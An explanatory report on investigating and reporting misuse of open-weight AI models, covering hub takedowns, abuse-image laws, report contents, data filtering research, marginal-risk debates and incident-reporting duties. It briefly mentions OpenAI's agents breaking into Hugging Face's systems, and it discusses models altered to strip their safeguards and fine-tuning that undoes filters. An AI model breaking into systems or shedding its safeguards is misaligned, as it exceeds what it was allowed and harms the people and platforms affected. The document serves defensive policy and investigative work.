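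A hub can easily judge fake login pages and hidden malware. Altered models are harder to judge, because Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks but not every model that lacks safeguards. When the company took down an altered GLM-5.3 in early October, it left up others that uploaders had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found several in November, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. Perhaps nobody had reported the others, or its staff saw a difference that outsiders can't.

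To get a file removed, it is more effective to quote the uploader's own description and the rule it breaks, and to list every offending file separately, than to argue about whether models without safeguards should be available to everyone. An investigator doesn't have to settle that argument. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, concedes that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but he thinks it unhelpful that Hugging Face makes such models available to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, replies that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

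Hugging Face's documentation has described a report button that opens a public discussion on the model's page. That is fine for a licence dispute, but a public complaint that a model depicts an abuse victim would advertise the model to people who would misuse it. Investigators should report such models through a hotline or write to the hub privately.

Removing a model from one hub also leaves copies on other sites. Models banned from Civitai remained in an archive and, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported, on Hugging Face. An investigator may therefore have to report the same file to several sites.

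### Payment companies

In 2025, after pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped users from earning money from content that showed real people and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or the site's currency, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

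Civitai banned models of real people the same month. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited both pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, so the payment companies may not have been the only cause. Journalists' articles about these models may also have helped draw the payment companies' attention to the site.

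A payment company can put a hub's whole business at risk, so it has more influence over the hub than most investigators do. But it can't pick out one harmful file, and the restrictions it demands may also affect lawful adult content. It has little influence over people who sell criminal chatbots for cryptocurrency or share models for free.

### Police and hotlines

Only the police can arrest an offender and seize the computer that shows which model made an image. In *United States v. Anderegg*, Instagram reported a Wisconsin man's account to NCMEC, whose tip reached the police. Investigators then found evidence of his prompts on his laptop. Prosecutors charged him in May 2024, alleging that he had used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of minors and had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram.

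Instagram noticed the man because he allegedly used its service to share the images, and he might have escaped notice if he had kept them to himself. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of such material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images proceed, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

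Europol announced a much larger case, Operation Cumberland, the same month. In November 2024, Danish police had arrested a man who made abuse images with AI and distributed them on a website he ran. Users paid a small amount online for a password. By the time of the announcement, the operation, which involved police in 19 countries, had identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. Europol did not say how Danish police first noticed the man or which model he used. The case is strong evidence of AI-generated abuse imagery, but outsiders can't attribute the images to a particular developer's model.

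Hotlines can protect victims before the police have identified anyone. The National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers* describes a gang that took pupils' photographs from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them and tried to blackmail the school. The IWF helped stop the images from being uploaded. This required the images or their hashes, but not the name of the gang or the model.

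Investigators outside Britain can usually find a hotline through INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines. Its members assess reports and work with the police and technology companies to get illegal material removed, including from servers in other countries.

### Laws against abuse-image generators

Europol said that a lack of national laws on AI-generated abuse material had made Operation Cumberland especially difficult. Britain already prohibits the images, but its government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May, says that models fine-tuned to make them were not yet illegal. Police who find such a model without any images may therefore have no offence to charge.

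The Act fills this gap by making it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers programs, electronic files and online services made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. Once the offence is in force, an outsider who finds such a model will have found evidence of a crime even if nobody has found an image made with it.

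The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as prospective in late August 2026, and ministers do not appear to have brought it into force since. The police will also have to show what the model was for. This should be easy if the model's page advertises abuse imagery, but harder if the file only reproduces a child's face. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

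The Act will make a precise report especially useful to a hub. A website that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A report that identifies the file and its purpose tells the hub what it is storing, while a vague complaint about "abusive models" might not. Hubs based abroad may dispute whether British law applies to them.

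The Act contains separate offences for tools that make fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on them.

The European Union is changing both its criminal law and its rules for AI companies. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on an updated directive on child sexual abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) says the directive would cover AI systems designed or adapted to produce abuse material. It still awaited formal adoption on 2 December, but Jeroen Lenaers, who negotiated it for the Parliament, expected member states to give final approval by the end of the year. They would then have three years to put it into national law, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU voert strengere straffen in voor kindermisbruik*, so some countries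 may not have the new offences until late 2029.

A ban under the EU's AI Act took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It prohibits providers from supplying systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or systems without adequate safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification". It also prohibits intentionally using an AI system to make the material. According to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the ban also covers non-consensual intimate imagery, and the national market surveillance authorities that enforce it can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

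These authorities are a new place to send findings about open-weight models, but the wording leaves them to decide who is responsible for an altered model. A developer could argue that fine-tuning is a significant modification, so whoever altered the model is responsible. It is less clear whether this argument applies when a user only has to add someone else's LoRA file. The threat of a fine also has little effect on an anonymous hobbyist, because the police would have to find them first.

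### What a useful report contains

Staff who receive a report need to find the right file and judge how serious the problem is without repeating the whole investigation. Even a large volume of reports can be of little use if they lack the details investigators need, as with Amazon's reports to NCMEC.

| Item | What to include | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| File | Its hash, its web address and the date of the visit | A hub can find the file and any identical copies |
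| Base model | The family and exact version, with a confidence rating for each | A developer can tell whether its model is involved |
| Evidence grade | Available, deployed, in harmful use, or linked to an illegal output or a victim | Nobody mistakes a suspicious name for proof of a crime |
| Method | How the investigator found the file, and whether anyone downloaded or ran it | Police can judge how far to rely on the evidence |
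| Urgency | Any continuing harm, any identifiable victim and how fast the file is spreading | Staff can decide what to handle first |
| Other recipients | Who else knows, and since when | Recipients can coordinate and avoid warning a suspect |

Hugging Face and Civitai display hashes for model files, so an investigator can usually copy the hash without downloading the file. Avoiding the download will matter more in Britain once possessing a generator of child abuse images becomes a crime. A report about child abuse imagery should never include the images.

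Suppose an investigator finds a LoRA file advertised for making sexual images of a named actress. The report to the hub could read: "The file with this hash has been on your site since 3 March. Its page advertises sexual images of a real adult, which your rules prohibit. The page lists SDXL as the base model, but we have not compared the weights to confirm this. We have not downloaded or run the file. Its download count rose by 400 last week."

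This is evidence of the first grade, because the investigator has seen a model but no image made with it. The report is still urgent because the actress is identifiable and the file is spreading. Proof that a criminal chatbot wrote phishing emails is evidence of a higher grade, but a report of it may be less urgent if the chatbot shut down a year ago.

A report can also be more urgent when the base model is more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it could write working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. A copy of GLM-5.3 altered so that it no longer refuses such requests is more urgent to report than a similar copy of a model that can barely write a working program.

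### When a victim can be identified

If the victim is a child, the people who can protect the child should hear before anyone who might warn the offender. A sensible order is:

1. The emergency services, if the child is in immediate danger, for example because someone is threatening them or the messages describe abuse that is still going on.
2. The police or an authorised hotline, which can check whether they already know the child, preserve evidence and have the images blocked.
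3. The hub or hosting company, unless the hotline has already contacted it.
4. The developer, who needs the name of the model and the file's hash but not the child's identity.
5. The public, after the file is offline and the police have had time to act.

Investigators should not contact the child's family themselves, because the offender may live in the same home. They should also be careful about approaching whoever runs an abusive service. When WIRED contacted the South Korean company whose image generator had exposed its users' pictures, the company shut the site down, but an operator who panics can also delete records that the police need.

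The second and third steps can conflict because the police may want a file left up while they identify its uploader, which gives more people time to copy it. The investigator can ask the police to set a date for reviewing the delay, and ask the hub to save the uploader's records before it removes the file. American companies that report abuse imagery to NCMEC must preserve the contents of the report for a year, so they can remove the file without destroying the evidence.

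Adult victims should usually hear about the finding first, unless telling them would put them in danger, because they may have their own views on whether to involve the police. Only they, or someone acting for them, can make a valid removal request under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since May 2026 has required many platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of such a request. StopNCII lets adults create hashes of these images on their own devices, so that participating companies can block copies without receiving the pictures.

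Both measures deal with images and leave the model online, so the investigator still needs to report it to the hub. If a collection contains thousands of models, the investigator can't contact everyone depicted before reporting it. They can report the whole collection at once and contact the people depicted, starting with those whose images are already circulating.

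## What findings by outsiders mean for release decisions and law

The developer of an open-weight model has to choose its safeguards before anyone outside has used the model, while outsiders' findings arrive months or years later. Some researchers conclude that developers should take more care before release. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some misuse is foreseeable when a developer releases a model.
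2. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
3. Outsiders discover only part of the misuse, and often late.
4. Safeguards that a developer builds in before release reduce the harm.

Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that developers who release capable video generators without curating the training data or adding other safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". They do not call for a ban on powerful open-weight models.

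### Foreseeable, permanent and partly hidden

The argument that developers could have foreseen misuse is strongest for realistic image and video generators. People were making sexual deepfakes with Stable Diffusion within months of its release, and the licences of several later video models forbid such imagery, so their developers clearly anticipated it. In 2021, it would have been much harder to predict the criminal chatbot that GPT-J reportedly powered two years later.

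The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), whose authors include Casper and Kamachee, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may happen. These offer a way to test whether rarer harms can be foreseen. Even if the predictions prove right, a developer could say that it had no reason to expect the attacker to choose its model.

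Hardly anyone disputes that released weights are permanent, and this limits how much harm a discovery can prevent. Suppose a model causes the same amount of harm every month for five years, and outsiders discover the misuse after eight months. If the model is closed and its developer can stop the misuse at once, the discovery prevents 52 of the 60 months of harm. If the model is open-weight, the discovery may prevent very little, even if it comes after only one month. The difference is smaller in practice, because people abandon old models and banned customers of closed models return under new names. But it is still a reason why faster detection can't replace care before release.

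Outsiders see only some misuse, so a developer can't plan to release a model, wait for reports and then decide whether it needed safeguards. But this limit supports the case for safeguards less than it may appear to, because hidden misuse could be common or rare, and a low count doesn't prove great harm. Whether safeguards are worthwhile still depends on how much harm is likely and how well they work.

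### Filtering the training data of image models

Kamachee and colleagues' main evidence that safeguards work is the history of Stable Diffusion. People built far fewer sexual models on the 2.x versions, whose training data Stability AI had filtered, than on the 1.x versions. Searches of Civitai for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x and 128 for 2.x. Stability AI seems to have given up such filtering for SDXL, and the same searches returned at least 300,000 results for it. The true number could be higher because Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search. SDXL also had 0.69 sexual models for every non-sexual one, a higher ratio than either earlier generation.

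This is good evidence that filtering made one model less attractive for sexual images, but weaker evidence that people made fewer of them, because anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using 1.5 and later switch to SDXL. The filtering may have moved the misuse to other models without reducing it.

Kamachee and colleagues call this objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that small obstacles still matter. They compare deepfakes with piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so an extra step may well discourage some of them. It is unlikely to stop members of abuse forums, who already train and exchange their own models.

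Filtering can also fail. Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data with an automated score for sexual content, yet Wan is the video model most consistently associated with such content. The company published no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too lenient or whether users restored the ability by fine-tuning.

Child-safety organisations recommend a different filter, which removes pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this idea with a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automated methods for detecting children found 94% of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. Models trained on filtered data were somewhat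 harder to misuse through prompts alone, but fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering out children give "no protection to open-weight models". Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks, such as drawing a playground.

The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they apply different standards. Creţu and colleagues argue that a safeguard for an open-weight model should make adapting the model about as much work as training a new one. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always defeat a filter, and judge a filter only by whether it deters some people. On the present evidence, filtering image data is worth doing to deter casual users, but developers can't claim that it makes a model safe to release.

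### Filtering knowledge from language models

Results for language models are more encouraging, at least for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

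The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material missing from their training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 fine-tuning steps a lot, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run more. They think the shortage of good training material may be a bigger obstacle, and that collecting it could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. The relatively harmless biology documents they used belong to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to create. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, such as a scientific paper. A second safeguard helped with this, but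 no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering proved ineffective when OpenAI researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Rathi and Radford (2026) got better results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is promising, but the largest model had just 1.8 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on a model hundreds of times larger.

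More fundamentally, filtering removes a model's knowledge but not its willingness to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable benefit from filtering out toxic text, and suspect that a model needs little precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Most of the language-model misuse that outsiders have documented needs little such knowledge. Writing a phishing email, rewriting propaganda or role-playing abuse takes ordinary writing skill, and the commands that LAMEHUG requested from Qwen took ordinary programming skill. Filtering therefore looks most useful against biological weapons, where outsiders have found the fewest cases, and least useful against the misuse they find most often.

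### Comparing harm with what already exists

Critics of stricter release rules object to judging open-weight models by the total harm done with them. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for measuring marginal risk instead, which is the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines or image-editing software. They propose identifying a threat, describing the existing risk and defences, looking for evidence that open models increase the risk, and asking how easily society could adapt. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps.

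Assessing marginal risk does not always favour release. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery, and later findings by hotlines and academics fit that judgement. They judged the risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, but this needs revisiting because open-weight models have since become much better at finding and exploiting those flaws.

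OpenAI used similar reasoning before it released gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release.

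Assessments of marginal risk can miss accumulated risk when each developer compares its model only with the latest competitor. If every release adds 5% to the existing risk, each one looks harmless, but 15 of them would more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Comparing new models with those available on a fixed date, as well as with current competitors, would reveal this increase.

Claims that a model adds little risk also need evidence. Outsiders see only part of the misuse of open-weight models, and closed providers choose what to publish about misuse of their models. Developers who cite a lack of reported cases as proof of low marginal risk are relying on this incomplete record, as are critics who assume the worst.

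### Defenders and the July 2026 letter

Open weights also help people who investigate and stop attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked them. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

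One incident does not show that open weights generally help defenders more than attackers. Closed providers could solve this problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model. But a team responding to an attack may not have time to apply for access or want to send evidence to another company's servers.

The wider dispute became public in July, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories argued that restrictions would drive development abroad and concentrate power in a few companies. The number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 within two weeks, according to the newsletter article *Cui Bono*. OpenAI and Google were not among the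 first signatories but signed within days (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he doubted that they make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence would take years. *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (Davison, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei also objects that open weights are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw.

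Amodei proposed keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping companies from copying models' abilities on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Cui Bono* observes that these measures suit Anthropic's business, and Masnick, in a headline, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and it is working with Palantir, another signatory, to build custom open-weight models for the US government.

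Nobody in this exchange asked for a general ban, so the remaining question is whether mandatory testing would itself be a premature restriction. The evidence from outside investigations supports testing in which testers also fine-tune an open-weight model as an attacker would, because altered copies account for much of the misuse and testing the model as released reveals little about them. A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 would add some evidence about real use. But Kamachee and colleagues warn that it may burden small developers and academics more than large companies, and people planning serious misuse might wait until they can download the model.

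### Duties to report serious incidents

Incident-reporting laws apply after release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act exempts only open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork.

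The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can designate smaller models. Many of the models that outsiders have found in misuse are well below this limit. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³,

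or about 7% of the threshold. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to its model card. Even at the chips' top speed, that would be less than 2% of the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such models, the people who developed them have no duty under this rule to report the abuse imagery or propaganda that others make with them.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if someone died. Meta declined to sign it that month.

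New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The final version closely follows a 2025 California law that focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. California's definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up incident-reporting requirements for the largest developers.

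Arkansas took another approach in April 2025. As Kamachee and colleagues describe, its attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make unlawful deepfakes if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards". Liability does not depend on what the developer knows about its users, but a court would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a model that anyone can alter.

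### Complying without usage data

A developer with no usage records can still comply with a duty to report what it learns. But if the deadline starts only when the developer learns something, the developer has a reason not to look. The European code partly addresses this by asking signatories to check police and media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases. It also suggests monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums. In practice, a developer of open-weight models would comply largely by reading what outside investigators publish.

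Besides reading outsiders' reports, a developer can search hubs for altered versions of its model, ask companies that host the model for totals of the abuse they detect, and keep dated notes of these checks. It could then show a regulator that it had looked for misuse, even if it had found none.

When it is unclear which model was used, a developer that waits for proof that its model was involved may never report anything. A provisional report with a confidence rating would be more useful, and the developer could correct it later.

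The duties are least clear for altered models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training a LoRA file almost never uses close to that much, so its maker usually has no reporting duty under these rules. The original developer, meanwhile, may argue that the altered version is no longer its product.

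### An intake channel and paid monitoring

An intake channel would give outsiders a known place to send findings and would record when developers became aware of them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected company. The paper is mainly about flaws rather than crimes, but a shared centre would suit open-weight misuse well because one finding can concern a developer, two hubs and a hosting company.

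To be useful, the centre would have to publish when it received each report, whom it told and how they responded. Outsiders could then check whether a developer already knew about a problem, which they mostly cannot do now. Suspected child abuse imagery would still have to go directly to hotlines or the police. The centre would also need staff to reject poor reports, or its totals could be as misleading as the CyberTipline's figures on generative AI.

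A channel can only pass on what somebody finds, so the search also needs funding. Regular monitoring need not be expensive. IWF analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 images in their first forum study. Repeating that assessment every month would take 1,050 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. Several people would have to share the work to limit their exposure, and other staff would have to find and collect the material. Monthly searches of the same kind would also show a trend.

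Scans for exposed servers could also follow a fixed method, with a published list of exclusions. Developers and hubs could pay into a common fund, as long as they had no say in which models the investigators examined.

Even with more money, outsiders would not find misuse that leaves no public trace, such as a private request for advice about a pathogen. Tests and filtering before release are the only precautions against such misuse that do not depend on somebody noticing it.
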